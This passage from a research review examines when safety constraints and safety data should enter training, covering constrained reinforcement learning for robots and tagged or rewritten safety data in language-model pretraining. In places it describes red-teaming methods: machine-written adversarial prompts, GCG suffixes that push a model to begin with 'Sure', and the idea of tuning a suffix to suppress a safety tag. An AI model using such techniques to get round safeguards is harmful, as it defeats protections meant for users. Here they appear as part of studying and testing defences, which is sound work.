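The average E covers the states that the current policy π visits and the actions that π′ would take there. A_C is the cost advantage, the extra future cost of taking action a in state s compared with following π. The left side of the first condition therefore predicts the cost of π′. The second condition limits the KL divergence between the two policies, because the prediction uses data from π and becomes unreliable if π′ behaves very differently. If no policy within the KL limit meets the cost limit, CPO takes a step that aims only to reduce cost.

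Achiam and colleagues prove that a policy chosen in this way can exceed the limit by at most

√(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the size of the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state. This can be a very loose guarantee. For example, if γ is 0.99 and δ is 0.01, the bound is 1,400 times ε. The working algorithm also only approximates the exact solution, so the team built in a margin by counting the estimated chance of soon entering an unsafe state as an additional cost.

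In practice CPO did much better than the bound requires. In simulations with a point-like robot, a four-legged robot and a humanoid, it brought cost almost directly to the limit and held it there. The ordinary Lagrangian update usually reached the limit by the end but overshot or overcorrected along the way. In the circle task, the four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until about update 350, when it learned to run and its cost spiked. The penalty weight had been high enough only while the robot could barely move. Raising the penalty on a fixed schedule has the same weakness, because a dangerous skill can appear before the penalty is strong enough to restrain it.

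Starting the Lagrangian weight very high is not a good substitute. At a starting weight of 1,000, the point robot stayed within the limit but could lose much of its reward. Achiam and colleagues add that the weight may fall before the robot discovers its most dangerous behavior.

Strict limits slow learning. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Jain, Kolb and Ravichandar (2023) trained a simulated robot hand with 24 joints to pick up a ball and carry it to a target. The policy first learned from 25 human demonstrations. During further training, the hand committed a violation whenever it left an imaginary cylinder between its starting position and the ball. The hand needed much more practice when the cylinder was narrow, and a lower limit on violations also slowed learning. The boundary at the ends of the cylinder had to be looser than planned because the hand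 could not learn to grasp the ball with the tighter one.

Larger penalties also slowed learning, even though they made the constraint no stricter. Jain and colleagues raised the cost limit in proportion to the penalty, so the hand could commit as many violations as before. The slowdown may have come from how the algorithm handles large numbers, which a developer could fix without loosening the limit.

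The hand trained with CPO committed fewer violations during training than two hands trained without a constraint, one of which had the costs subtracted from its reward. It also committed fewer in 500 trials afterward, and all three succeeded at least 95 percent of the time. In this task, a strict limit from the start reduced violations during and after training but required extra practice. Jain and colleagues varied how strict the limit was but never changed it during a run, so they did not test whether tightening the limit gradually would have avoided the extra practice.

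### ESB-CPO: an extra budget that shrinks

In *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that strict safety limits early in training can also make the final policy worse. A robot trained to avoid obstacles from the beginning may settle on a long detour. If it ignores them at first, it may find the direct route and can then learn to avoid collisions along it. Their method, ESB-CPO, keeps CPO's update but changes the way CPO predicts cost.

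Let V(s) be the expected future cost from state s, and s′ the state that follows. In place of the cost advantage, ESB-CPO uses

V(s′) − V(s) + [α(1 − β) / (1 − α)] V(s′)

The first two terms measure whether the robot has moved somewhere more dangerous. The last term puts extra weight on dangerous states, and the factors α and β control its size.

β depends on how much of the cost limit the robot has left in the current episode. As long as some remains, β is 1 and the extra term is zero. Once the robot exceeds the limit, β falls toward zero and the extra term grows. α applies to the whole update. The fraction in brackets is 9(1 − β) when α is 0.9, 1 − β when α is 0.5, and about 0.11(1 − β) when α is 0.1.

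CPO predicts how each update will change the cost. If an update steers the robot away from danger, the extra term that puts more weight on danger exaggerates the predicted improvement, which loosens the safety limit. Suppose the limit is 50, the current cost is 60, and an update would really lower the cost to 56. Without the extra term, CPO would reject this update in favor of a safer one. If the term triples the predicted improvement from 4 to 12, the predicted cost is 48 and the update is acceptable, which leaves more room to pursue reward. If an update steers the robot toward danger, the term exaggerates the predicted harm and so tightens the limit. Most early updates make the robot safer, so the extra budget is usually positive.

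Progress toward safety triggers the withdrawal of this budget:

λ ← max(0, λ + ηP)

α = tanh(k e^λ)

Here P is the change in cost predicted with the new measure, η is a step size, and k is a constant that the developer sets. Updates that reduce the predicted cost make P negative, which lowers λ and α and shrinks the budget. Xu and colleagues describe α as falling from nearly 1 to 0, but by their formula it can't fall below tanh(k), because λ can't be negative. The budget reaches zero only when the robot stays within its limit, which makes β equal to 1.

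Xu and colleagues start from CPO's bounds and argue that, since the extra budget vanishes for a safe policy, the finished policy should stay within the limit as well as one trained with CPO. This argument is reasonable, but it is not a new proof, and it does not limit the robot's violations early in training, while the budget is large.

They tested the method on four simulated tasks:

- a four-legged robot navigating to a goal among obstacles
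- a car-like robot pushing a box to a goal
- a ball-shaped robot reaching a series of goals
- a drone flying in a circle without leaving a safe region

Xu and colleagues compared ESB-CPO with CPO, TRPO (which ignores costs), a Lagrangian method, and a method based on Lyapunov functions (a tool from control theory for proving stability). They plot the results as learning curves and give no table of final rewards and costs. They report that ESB-CPO matched or beat the best of the other methods on reward and finished within the cost limit or very close to it.

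The trade-off is clearest in the drone's training curves. Early in training, its reward and safety cost were both high, close to those of the drone trained without a limit, and then its cost gradually fell. For the four-legged robot, the team set the limit near the cost of an unconstrained robot. ESB-CPO eventually performed about as well as unconstrained training, while some other methods did much worse, which suggests that strict methods can reduce a robot's performance even when the limit is generous.

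A further comparison, on the drone and box-pushing tasks, removed only the extra weight on danger. Restoring it significantly raised reward, though cost was slightly higher than with the alternatives. ESB-CPO therefore increased harm during training and produced a finished policy that performed better than CPO's but was only about as safe. Xu and colleagues did not compare ESB-CPO with ordinary CPO under a cost limit that simply falls over time, so it is unclear whether the complicated cost measure is necessary.

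### Simmer: starting strict and loosening

If harm during training is the main concern, the limit can instead start stricter than its target and then loosen to reach it. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) call this method Simmer in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*. They had noticed that robots with stricter limits had smaller bursts of unsafe behavior early in training, perhaps because a policy quickly learns to avoid the most dangerous actions.

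Simmer also adds a number to what the robot observes, the remaining safety budget z. It starts at the limit d and changes with each cost c:

z ← (z − c) / γ

Two robots at the same spot may need to act differently if one has already used up its allowance. Without z, the policy can't distinguish between them.

The program raises the limit when measured costs are well below it and lowers it again when they are well above it. One version follows a planned series of limits and corrects it with a proportional-integral controller. The other learns by trial and error whether to raise, lower or keep the limit.

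In a task where a pendulum had to swing upright without entering a forbidden range of angles, both versions reduced the number of training episodes that broke the limit, but an initial burst of violations remained. Sootla and colleagues consider such a burst inevitable for a robot that starts with no knowledge of its surroundings, though a lower starting limit makes it smaller.

They also added Simmer to the PID controller of Stooke and colleagues, this time raising the limit from 10 to 25 in steps of 5 on a preset schedule. In Safety Gym tasks, rewards were about the same as with the PID controller alone, and costs were generally lower, including over training as a whole. The schedule can't be credited with all of the improvement, because keeping the limit below 25 for part of the run increases the total safety pressure, and the Simmer robots could also observe their remaining budget. In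 the pendulum task with a limit on average cost, that observation alone removed almost all violations and made the schedule unnecessary.

Simmer needs more practice, because the robot in effect learns a series of safe policies. It also assumes that the robot can do the task at every limit in the series, including the strictest. If it can't, starting with a strict limit may again leave the robot standing still, so whether a schedule should tighten or loosen the limit depends partly on how hard the task is under the strictest one.

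The safety standard can also stay fixed while the performance standard changes. *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2023) sorts a robot's attempts into good ones to imitate and bad ones to avoid. An attempt that exceeds the safety limit always counts as bad, but the reward an attempt must earn to count as good changes as the robot learns.

### A teacher that prevents accidents

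*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to let a robot make mistakes early in training without real harm. An automatic teacher watches the robot (the student) and moves it to a safe state when it gets close to danger. Each rescue counts against a separate limit, so the student has a reason to stop relying on the teacher. If the limits on rescues and accidents during training add up to no more than the original accident limit, a student that meets both will also be safe without the teacher. If the teacher steps in before every route to danger, no accidents happen during training.

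One of the two tests was a grid world in which the student had to reach a goal without falling into a lake. The best curriculum began with rescues that returned the student to its position one step earlier, then switched to rescues that sent it back to the start. At the same time, the limit on rescues tightened from 0.1 per episode to none. This schedule starts loose and tightens, but it limits the number of rescues, not the number of accidents.

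The teacher moves the student to the next stage when the student's average reward is high enough and its violation rate is low enough. The teacher learns these thresholds and the order of the stages by training one student after another and comparing their final performance. This took 30 students for the grid world.

The second test was a game in which a spacecraft must land on a pad surrounded by rough ground. The teacher could enforce a narrow or a wide safety corridor, and the best curriculum began with the narrow one. Turchetta and colleagues trained ten students under each of four arrangements and measured harm during and after training.

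| Arrangement | Average failures during training | Failure rate of the finished policy |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 1,228.8 | 7.9% |
| Narrow corridor throughout | 1.0 | 30.0% |
| Wide corridor throughout | 3.4 | 17.6% |
| Narrow corridor, then wide | 1.6 | 10.5% |

The ranking depends almost entirely on whether one counts crashes during training or failures afterward. Students with no teacher crashed more than a thousand times in training but became the safest pilots. Those that always had the narrow corridor hardly ever crashed in training, but they failed in almost a third of their landings once the teacher was gone. The corridor had kept them away from large parts of the environment, so they had never learned to handle those parts.

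The two-stage curriculum came close to the best result on both measures. The gap of 2.6 percentage points between its students and those without a teacher may not mean much. When Turchetta and colleagues reused the curriculum for students with noisy sensors, the failure rate was 10.5 percent with the teacher and 11.8 percent without. For students with a simpler network, it was 6.6 percent with the teacher and 6.1 percent without. In both cases the teacher cut training failures from more than 1,300 to fewer than 3.

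These results depend on a rescue system that can recognize danger in time and reliably undo it. Turchetta and colleagues cite aircraft systems that prevent stalls and collisions as real examples. Without such a system, a developer who loosens the limit early in training must either accept more accidents or keep that part in simulation.

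## Human preferences from the first token of pretraining

A language model in pretraining has no users to harm, so a safety objective that starts this early is worthwhile only if it improves the finished model. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) were the first to test this directly, in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They gave some models feedback on their training text from the first token of pretraining, and others only after half or nine-tenths of the run.

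### Three tasks and their scorers

Every model had 124 million weights, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and trained on 3.32 billion tokens, which is about the most efficient amount for a model that small. The feedback concerned three kinds of unwanted text:

- Toxic language, in 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a large public text collection. A classifier called Detoxify estimates the probability that a sentence is offensive.
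- Personal information, in text from the same collection. A program called Scrubadub looks for names, email addresses, phone numbers and similar details, and the score is the number it finds per character.
- Poor code style, in 1.5 million Python files. Another program counts violations of PEP 8, Python's official style guide, again per character.

The "human preferences" in the title are the outputs of these programs, not hand ratings of the training text. Only Detoxify learned from people's judgments of what is offensive.

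To test a finished model, the team had it generate 4,096 short texts without a prompt, then scored them with the same program that had scored the training text. The average of these scores is the model's misalignment score, and lower is better.

### Conditional training

The most successful method, conditional training, keeps the unwanted text and labels it. A program splits each document into sentences (or lines of code) and scores each one. It puts a "good" tag in front of those whose score meets a threshold and a "bad" tag in front of the rest. The model then learns to predict the next token as usual, including the tags.

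Here is how a short document might look in the personal information task:

| Sentence | Details found | Tag |
|---|---|---|
| The library opens at nine. | 0 | good |
| Email Dana Reyes at dana@example.com to book a room. | 2 | bad |
| Parking is free. | 0 | good |

The model still learns from the second sentence what an email address looks like and how people book rooms, but it learns to expect such sentences after a bad tag. At generation time, the developer starts the model's text with a good tag. For toxicity and personal information, the team also set the probability of both tags to zero during generation, so the model couldn't switch to bad text partway through by generating a bad tag.

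Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, his doctoral thesis, describes this as conditioning a probability distribution on evidence:

p(x | good) ∝ p(x) p(good | x)

Here p(x) is the probability of a text x in the training data, and p(good | x) is the probability that the scorer tags it good. Suppose that "To book a room, contact" continues with an email address half the time and with "the front desk" the other half. An ordinary model learns to produce the address 50 percent of the time. If the scorer catches every address, a conditional model with the good tag never produces one. If the scorer misses one address in ten, the probability is

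(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.09

The conditional model would then still give out an address 9 percent of the time. The test would not reveal this, because the same scorer grades the finished model.

The threshold can be very strict. In a post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, the team explains that only about the safest 5 percent of sentences got the good tag, so plenty of harmless text got the bad tag.

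### Other ways to use the scores

Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with ordinary pretraining and four other methods, which differ in how they treat text with a bad score.

| Method | Treatment of text with a bad score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | The model learns to imitate it. |
| Filtering | The program removes documents with a poor average score. |
| Conditional training | The model learns to produce it after a bad tag. |
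| Unlikelihood training | The model learns to make each of its tokens less likely. |
| Reward-weighted regression | It counts for less, because the program multiplies each passage's loss by exp(R/β), where R is the passage's reward (higher for better text) and β is a constant. |
| Advantage-weighted regression | It counts for less if its reward is lower than the model predicted. |

On toxicity, the misalignment score was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training. Unlikelihood training also did well on toxicity but helped only slightly on the other two tasks. The two regression methods helped little on any task and made the models less capable.

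Filtering was the strongest competitor and had the best score for code style, but it discards text. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) filtered a web collection for toxicity at three thresholds, and the strictest left 22 percent of the documents. Korbak and colleagues kept the best quarter of their documents and trained on that quarter about four times to use the full token budget. They roughly estimated capability by how closely each model's probabilities matched those of a much larger model, either GPT-3 or its coding counterpart, Codex. By this measure, filtering reduced capability more than any other method on the personal information and code tasks.

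Conditional training had little effect on language ability. The team fine-tuned the toxicity and personal information models on eight language tasks from the GLUE benchmark. Ordinary models averaged 72.1 in both cases, while conditional models averaged 71.4 for toxicity and 72.5 for personal information. Conditional models were slightly better at guessing the last word of a passage, but they were worse at solving programming problems and their text was less varied.

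The GLUE results are some evidence against the worry that a safety objective at the start of training holds back a model that hasn't yet learned the language. But conditional training is a mild case, since it removes no text and adds only a tag per sentence. A developer who replaces 5 percent of the early text with explanations of why requests are dangerous might see a different result.

### Feedback from the start, halfway or near the end

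For the timing comparison, the team took ordinary models that were 50 or 90 percent of the way through pretraining and fine-tuned them on the remaining text with feedback. All the models saw the same text in the same order. These are the results of conditional training on personal information:

| Tokens without tags | Tokens with tags | Misalignment score | Roughly one detail per |
|---|---|---|---|
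| None | 3.32 billion | 0.0013 | 770 characters |
| 1.66 billion | 1.66 billion | 0.0018 | 560 characters |
| 3.0 billion | 330 million | 0.0023 | 430 characters |

For the last row, the paper gives 3.3 billion fine-tuning tokens in its discussion of the results, 300 million in its description of the setup, and 330 million in its figure captions. The LessWrong post also gives 330 million. A tenth of the 3.32 billion token budget is 332 million, so 3.3 billion must be an error, which the thesis repeats. The paper also calls early feedback "two to three times more effective" than the shorter fine-tuning, but the reported scores differ by a factor of about 1.8.

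The gap was clear on toxicity too, and neither fine-tuned model matched the conditional model on any of the three tasks. Recency can't explain the gap, because every model ended its training on tagged text.

In their LessWrong post, the team proposes the Fresh Start Hypothesis, that it is "easier to learn desirable behavior than to forget undesirable behavior", but says they have no strong evidence for it. The hypothesis is also an odd fit for conditional training, because the conditionally trained model learns the undesirable behavior too. Its fresh start, if it had one, was learning from the beginning to distinguish the two kinds of text.

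### Adversarial prompts

Text generated without a prompt reveals little about what a hostile user could get out of a model. The team therefore had InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, write prompts meant to draw out offensive replies, personal details or badly styled code. In each round, the team gave it four earlier prompts, chosen mostly from those that had worked best, and it wrote 20 more. The team ran ten rounds and repeated the whole procedure ten times.

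On toxicity and personal information, the models with feedback throughout pretraining resisted attack better than those with feedback only in the last tenth, and usually better than those with feedback only in the last half. On personal information, the conditional model took ten rounds of attack to reach the score that a fine-tuned model reached after one.

No method made the models safe, and their scores were still getting worse in the tenth round. Average scores can also hide bad individual cases. Among the prompts the paper lists for toxicity, the worst average score was 0.96 for the ordinary model and 0.16 for the conditional one. But on personal information, the conditional model scored 0.058 on a prompt that was a list of email addresses, which was worse than the ordinary model's 0.036 on its worst listed prompt. A good tag at the beginning evidently has limited influence when the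 rest of the prompt encourages bad output.

### Earlier feedback or more feedback

The model that received feedback from the start also received twice as much of it as the model that began halfway through, and ten times as much as the one that began late. Korbak and colleagues seem to accept that this difference helps explain their results, since they conclude that a model's alignment is closely tied to how much feedback it receives.

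Timing may also matter. Increasing the tagged tokens fivefold, from 330 million to 1.66 billion, lowered the personal information score by 0.0005. Tagging from the start of pretraining only doubled the amount again, but lowered the score by another 0.0005. If additional feedback brings diminishing returns, the second improvement should have been smaller. This evidence is weak because it rests on three rounded scores and the fine-tuned models had other disadvantages.

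One disadvantage was that the two tag tokens were new to the models. Adding them made the models worse for about the first 100 million tokens of fine-tuning, nearly a third of the shortest run.

The learning rate also differed. The team restarted the learning rate schedule for fine-tuning, as is standard. In the personal information task, the halfway model trained at 0.0001, a fifth of the rate in conditional pretraining, and its batches were twice as large, so it took half as many steps over the same amount of text. The team had searched for good settings separately for each method, but the smaller and fewer steps may still have left more of the old behavior in place. On toxicity, the learning rate and batch size were the same for both methods and a gap still appeared, so these settings can't be the whole explanation. The restart may even have helped the fine-tuned models, as it helped Pawlak's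 networks.

In one comparison, Korbak and colleagues did keep the amount of training with tags equal. They reversed the order used for the halfway model, with tags in the first half of the run and ordinary training in the second. They plot the two models' misalignment scores in an appendix but give no numbers, and recency would favor the halfway model, which trained with tags last. Later experiments that divide a fixed amount of data between pretraining and post-training separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount more directly.

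The experiment also doesn't show whether the effects of early feedback last. The team measured misalignment as soon as training with feedback ended. They later fine-tuned the models on GLUE, but measured only accuracy on its language tasks, not whether the models had become more offensive.

Some developers may not care whether the benefit comes from giving feedback earlier or from giving more of it. When the feedback comes from a program that takes little compute to run, starting early is an easy way to give the model a lot of it. Korbak and colleagues note that even their late model spent 10 percent of its training on feedback, while the fine-tuning projects they cite spent between 0.1 and 1.6 percent. Their result is still a poor guide to how the models would compare after modern post-training. They also tried reinforcement learning as the late method but left it out because it did worse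 than supervised fine-tuning. In the LessWrong post, they expect conditional pretraining to reduce but not replace the reinforcement learning from human feedback that an assistant needs.

The models were also tiny. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on about 4,500 times as many tokens. A reader of the post asked whether the results would hold for models with billions of weights, and the team said they weren't sure. Misalignment kept falling as training went on, which they considered weak evidence that the method would work in larger models.

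### Larger models and richer labels

Later projects have used tags in larger models, though most changed several things at once. Korbak and colleagues mention that the developers of Google's PaLM 2 got good results on toxicity by tagging only a fraction of the pretraining data. Other researchers have used harmfulness tags in a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, address the weakness that the list of email addresses exposed. An ordinary tag is in the same stream of text as the user's prompt, so the prompt can outweigh it. They replaced the two tags with 844 labels for features of the upcoming text and fed these through a separate network, which the main model can read but the prompt can't alter. They then trained another model to write prompts to make the steered model drop a chosen concept. The attacking model succeeded for 2 of 37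 concepts with their 3-billion-parameter model, and for 21 of 47 with a similar-sized model fine-tuned to follow written steering instructions.

The two models also had different architectures and pretraining data, so this isn't a clean comparison of early and late training. A better-controlled test used two models of about 400 million parameters with the same data and training recipe. After the attacks, the concept still scored at least 1.25 out of 2 in the model with the separate channel and at most 0.83 in the ordinary one. The concepts were general, so the test doesn't show whether a rule against harmful help would survive the attacks as well. Castillo and colleagues also estimate that labeling enough text for a run without repetition would take about half as much computation as the pretraining itself, whereas Korbak and colleagues had expected scoring to take little.

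Some evidence suggests that tags can work even when added very late in training. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) tagged documents by quality, from low to high, to make models more capable. Tagging part of the data from the start raised a 7.5-billion-parameter model's average on eight benchmarks from 43.1 to 48.7. They also trained a 12-billion-parameter model further on code after it had already trained on 12 trillion tokens. It then solved 65.8 percent of problems on one programming test with tags and 55.2 percent without them. After 18 trillion tokens, tags still helped on that test but hurt on another. Gains were smaller in supervised fine-tuning, which Cui and colleagues attribute to data that is already carefully selected.

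In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) did measure safety. Instead of tags, they used an existing assistant model to rewrite unsafe passages and to judge the new model's own continuations of a document. The new model, with 1.4 billion parameters, learned from the best continuations. Safety improved by 14.4 percent relative to ordinary pretraining when the model started from random weights, and by 18.5 percent when it started from pretrained weights. The second result shows that feedback can improve a model's safety without being there from the first token, but the two percentages have different baselines, so they don't show that starting later is better.

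## Safety data introduced after 0, 20, 60 or 100 percent of pretraining

Unlike Korbak and colleagues, Sam and colleagues tested whether an early start still helps after a model has trained on something else. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each and varied when they introduced safety data. Training each model took about a week on 32 H100 processors, which helps explain why such comparisons are rare.

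### Rewritten text, refusals and a warning tag

Several of the same researchers had built the safety data for an earlier project, *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025). They began by scoring web pages for harm, from 0 (harmless) to 5. Two classifiers scored each page and the higher score counted, because the team cared more about catching harmful text than about sparing harmless text. They then made three kinds of safety data:

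- **Rewritten pages.** A language model rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3 to keep the facts and explain the harm. One page showed a souvenir postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota without comment. In the new version, a child asks about the postcard and a parent explains the racism behind it. The rewritten pages came to about 100 billion tokens.
- **Refusals and moral education.** Pages with scores of 4 or 5 became conversations in which one person makes a harmful request and the other politely declines and explains why. The team also turned these conversations into articles about ethics.
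- **A warning tag.** The team inserted a special tag at random positions in harmful passages, about once every 20 tokens. Harmless text never got the tag. This resembles conditional training, except that the tag can appear anywhere in a passage, even before the harmful part.

The tag becomes useful when the finished model generates text. Ordinary beam search builds several candidate replies in parallel and keeps the most probable ones after each token. SafeBeam, the team's version, also computes how likely the model is to produce the warning tag next for each candidate. It discards the half of the candidates with the highest tag probabilities and keeps the most probable of the rest. For example, if four candidates have tag probabilities of 0.30, 0.20, 0.02 and 0.01, SafeBeam drops the first two, even if they are the most probable continuations.

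Maini and colleagues gave all their models the same instruction tuning, which included examples of refusals. Afterward, every model refused nearly all harmful requests. Differences appeared only after benign fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The table shows each model's attack success rate after this fine-tuning, meaning the share of harmful requests it complied with.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after math fine-tuning |
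|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus articles about ethics | 20.0% |

Adding the tag and SafeBeam lowered the rate to about 8 percent. When Maini and colleagues added the tag only during instruction tuning, after standard pretraining, the rate was about 30 percent. They take this as evidence that the tag must be present from the start. However, the model with the early tag seems to have also been trained on the rewritten pages and refusals, so the timing of the tag probably explains only part of the gap.

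### What the delayed models saw first

When safety data started late, Sam and colleagues first trained the model only on text that had scored as safe, not on ordinary web text. At the start point, they added the rewritten pages and refusals. In one set of runs, they also added tagged harmful text at that point, and another set left out the tag.

When safety data started at 20 percent, the model saw 120 billion tokens of safe text, then 480 billion tokens from the mix with safety data. When it started at 60 percent, the split was 360 billion and 240 billion. The 100 percent model got no safety data, so it shows the effect of filtering alone.

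None of the four schedules starts with unfiltered text, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a developer pretrains on the raw web and adds safety data partway through, which is probably more common. Unlike the models in this experiment, which only had to learn what they were missing, a model trained that way would have to unlearn harmful habits.

### Results by measure

Sam and colleagues tested each model after pretraining, after instruction tuning, and after one pass through the GSM8K problems. They generated text both with standard decoding, which picks each token at random from the ten most likely, and with SafeBeam. The table shows which starting points did best.

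| Test | Best start, standard decoding | Best start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Completing harmful text, before instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, after instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, after math fine-tuning | About 20% | 0% |
| Harmful requests with adversarial suffixes | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |
| Answering harmless requests | 0% or 20%, by a little | Later starts, by a little |

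With standard decoding, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe before instruction tuning. The timing effect was clearest after math fine-tuning, the table's only test of retention. The recommended start based on this result is after 20 to 60 percent of training in the abstract, about 20 percent in the results section, and 0 or 20 percent in the conclusion, so only a 20 percent start fits all three.

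An adversarial suffix is a string of odd-looking characters that an attacker adds to a request. The team used an algorithm called GCG, which adjusts the string over 500 steps to make the model as likely as possible to begin its reply with "Sure". With standard decoding, the point at which safety data was introduced made no noticeable difference to how often these attacks worked. With SafeBeam, the models that started safety data at 20 or 60 percent resisted the attacks significantly better than the others. The attack targeted only the word "Sure", so it wasn't designed to defeat SafeBeam. An attacker who knew about the tag could also search for a suffix that makes the tag less likely.

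To test for over-refusal, Sam and colleagues gave the models harmless requests from a standard instruction set. With standard decoding, models with early safety data complied slightly more often. With SafeBeam, they complied slightly less often, but their answers were more helpful when they did. Some of SafeBeam's advantage with an early start may therefore come from greater general caution. For example, a reply ends immediately if the model produces the warning tag, even if the request was harmless.

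The team also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell safe from harmful web text. The probe worked best on models that had safety data from the start. The advantage was slight without the tag and larger with it. Sam and colleagues suggest that these models learned a closer link between the tag and harmful content, which would explain why SafeBeam works well with them. The suffix results don't fit this explanation, because the models with the cleanest separation in those results were not the most robust under SafeBeam.

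Starting early did not reduce capability. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 37.2, 36.7, 35.6 and 36.1 percent for starts at 0, 20, 60 and 100 percent of pretraining. Most of the gap between the 0 and 100 percent starts comes from TriviaQA, where the four scores were 12.7, 10.0, 5.8 and 6.0 percent. Without TriviaQA, the averages are 41.3, 41.2, 40.5 and 41.1 percent. The early models may not know more trivia. In Maini and colleagues' tests, models scored 34.6 percent on TriviaQA after training on safe pages alone and 33.3 percent with the rewritten pages, refusals and ethics articles. Sam and colleagues included no example answers in their trivia prompts, so early practice with question-and-answer dialogues may have helped the models reply in the expected form. The results agree with Korbak and colleagues' finding that an early start does little harm to language ability.

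Sam and colleagues changed their main conclusion between two versions of the paper. In the January 2026 abstract, they favored introducing safety data early. In the February abstract, they concluded that it is best to delay safety data for standard decoding but to include it from the start of pretraining for SafeBeam. The later conclusion fits the results better.

The differences between neighboring starting points may also be partly noise, because the team appears to have pretrained one model per schedule and setup. The error bands in the safety plots come from generating text five times with the same model, so they don't show how much results would change if the team repeated pretraining with new random weights.

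### Why filtering alone can make a model less safe

Both projects found that models trained only on safe text were less safe than models that had also seen rewritten harmful text. Maini and colleagues think this is because a model that never sees harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, give a more specific account. A network has to represent more features of text than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different features overlap. They define the entanglement of feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

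E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, over all j ≠ i

Here v_i is the unit vector in the direction of feature i. An entanglement of 0 means the direction is perpendicular to all the others, and 1 means it lies along the same line as another. In a toy network with 12 features and 4 dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by 0.43 or more. When the team trained such networks with too little data about some features, those features were more entangled than the rest. Their entanglement dropped sharply as the team added data about them.

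If toxicity works the same way, a model trained on filtered text will represent it poorly, and post-training to reduce toxicity will also suppress unrelated things. To test this, the team trained models with about 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0 to 25 percent. Linear probes detected toxicity more accurately in the model trained with the most 4chan text than in the one trained with none.

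The team then tried to make the models less toxic, using methods including preference optimization and steering. Steering finds the directions in the network that correspond to toxicity and shifts the activations away from them as the model generates text. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 for replies to one set of prompts.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean data only | 10% toxic data |
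|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Preference optimization | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Toxic data made the untreated model worse but made the treatments work much better. Weak steering of the model with toxic data gave a lower toxicity score than strong steering of the clean model, and it did less damage to general language ability. Strong steering brought the score of the model with toxic data to 2.6, but it damaged that model more than the clean one. Supervised fine-tuning, however, benefited very little, as its toxicity score fell only from 39.3 to 37.6.

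The benefit for resistance to attack was smaller. Without steering, GCG attacks succeeded about 80 percent of the time against both models. With strong steering, the rates were 46 percent for the clean model and 38.5 percent for the model trained with toxic data.

These results help explain why plain filtering did badly in Sam and colleagues' experiment, but they don't show whether timing matters, because Li and colleagues did not compare toxic data early in training with toxic data late in training. Rewritten text may also be a better compromise than raw 4chan posts, since a model can learn about harmful content from it without seeing abusive language to imitate.

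### Timing or amount

The models that started on safety data earlier also got more of it. Sam and colleagues reply that more safety data did not consistently make models safer. This is correct for standard decoding, where the model with the most safety data was usually not the safest.

This reply rules out the explanation that more safety data is always better, but not the possibility that a middle amount is best. Li and colleagues found this pattern without changing the timing. As the share of toxic data rose from 0 to 20 percent in steps of 5, their toxicity scores after preference optimization were 38.9, 33.9, 27.5, 26.9 and 29.3. If the best amount of safety data is between 40 and 80 percent of what the earliest model received, a start at 20 or 60 percent would look best even if timing had no effect. The experiment didn't include a model that trained on a weaker mix from the beginning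 and received the same total amount of safety data as one of the delayed models, which would help to settle this.

The dose explanation is harder to dismiss for SafeBeam and the linear probes, because starting at 0 percent gave the best results on most of these measures and also supplied the most tagged text.

Recency can't explain the differences between the models that started safety data at 0, 20 and 60 percent, since all three finished pretraining on the mix with safety data. It might explain part of the poor result for the 100 percent model, which finished on safe text alone.

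Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may become more durably safe if it first absorbs ordinary safe text. The models that start at 0 and 20 percent both get the safety mix throughout the last 80 percent of training. If the earlier safety data had no effect because the model couldn't yet understand it, the two models would be about equally safe. For the delayed model to be safer, either the early safety data must do some harm or the additional ordinary text must do some good. In the runs with tags, the harm might come from the tagged passages, which expose the model to dangerous content before it can make much use of the warning. Sam and colleagues don't test this possibility.

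### Where filtering works

Filtering has a better record when the goal is to keep a model from knowing something. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce models that lack knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of more selectively chosen text during midtraining.

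The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. The weak filter sent those documents to a classifier, which put the harmless ones back. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation. The team measured dangerous knowledge with questions about related but less sensitive biology. One format showed the model all the possible answers, and the other scored each answer separately, which makes guessing harder.

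| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | Average score on dangerous biology | Average score on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| Strong | Strong | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| Strong | Weak | 30.4% | 57.9% |
| Weak | Weak | 30.5% | 57.4% |
| Weak | Strong | 31.0% | 56.2% |

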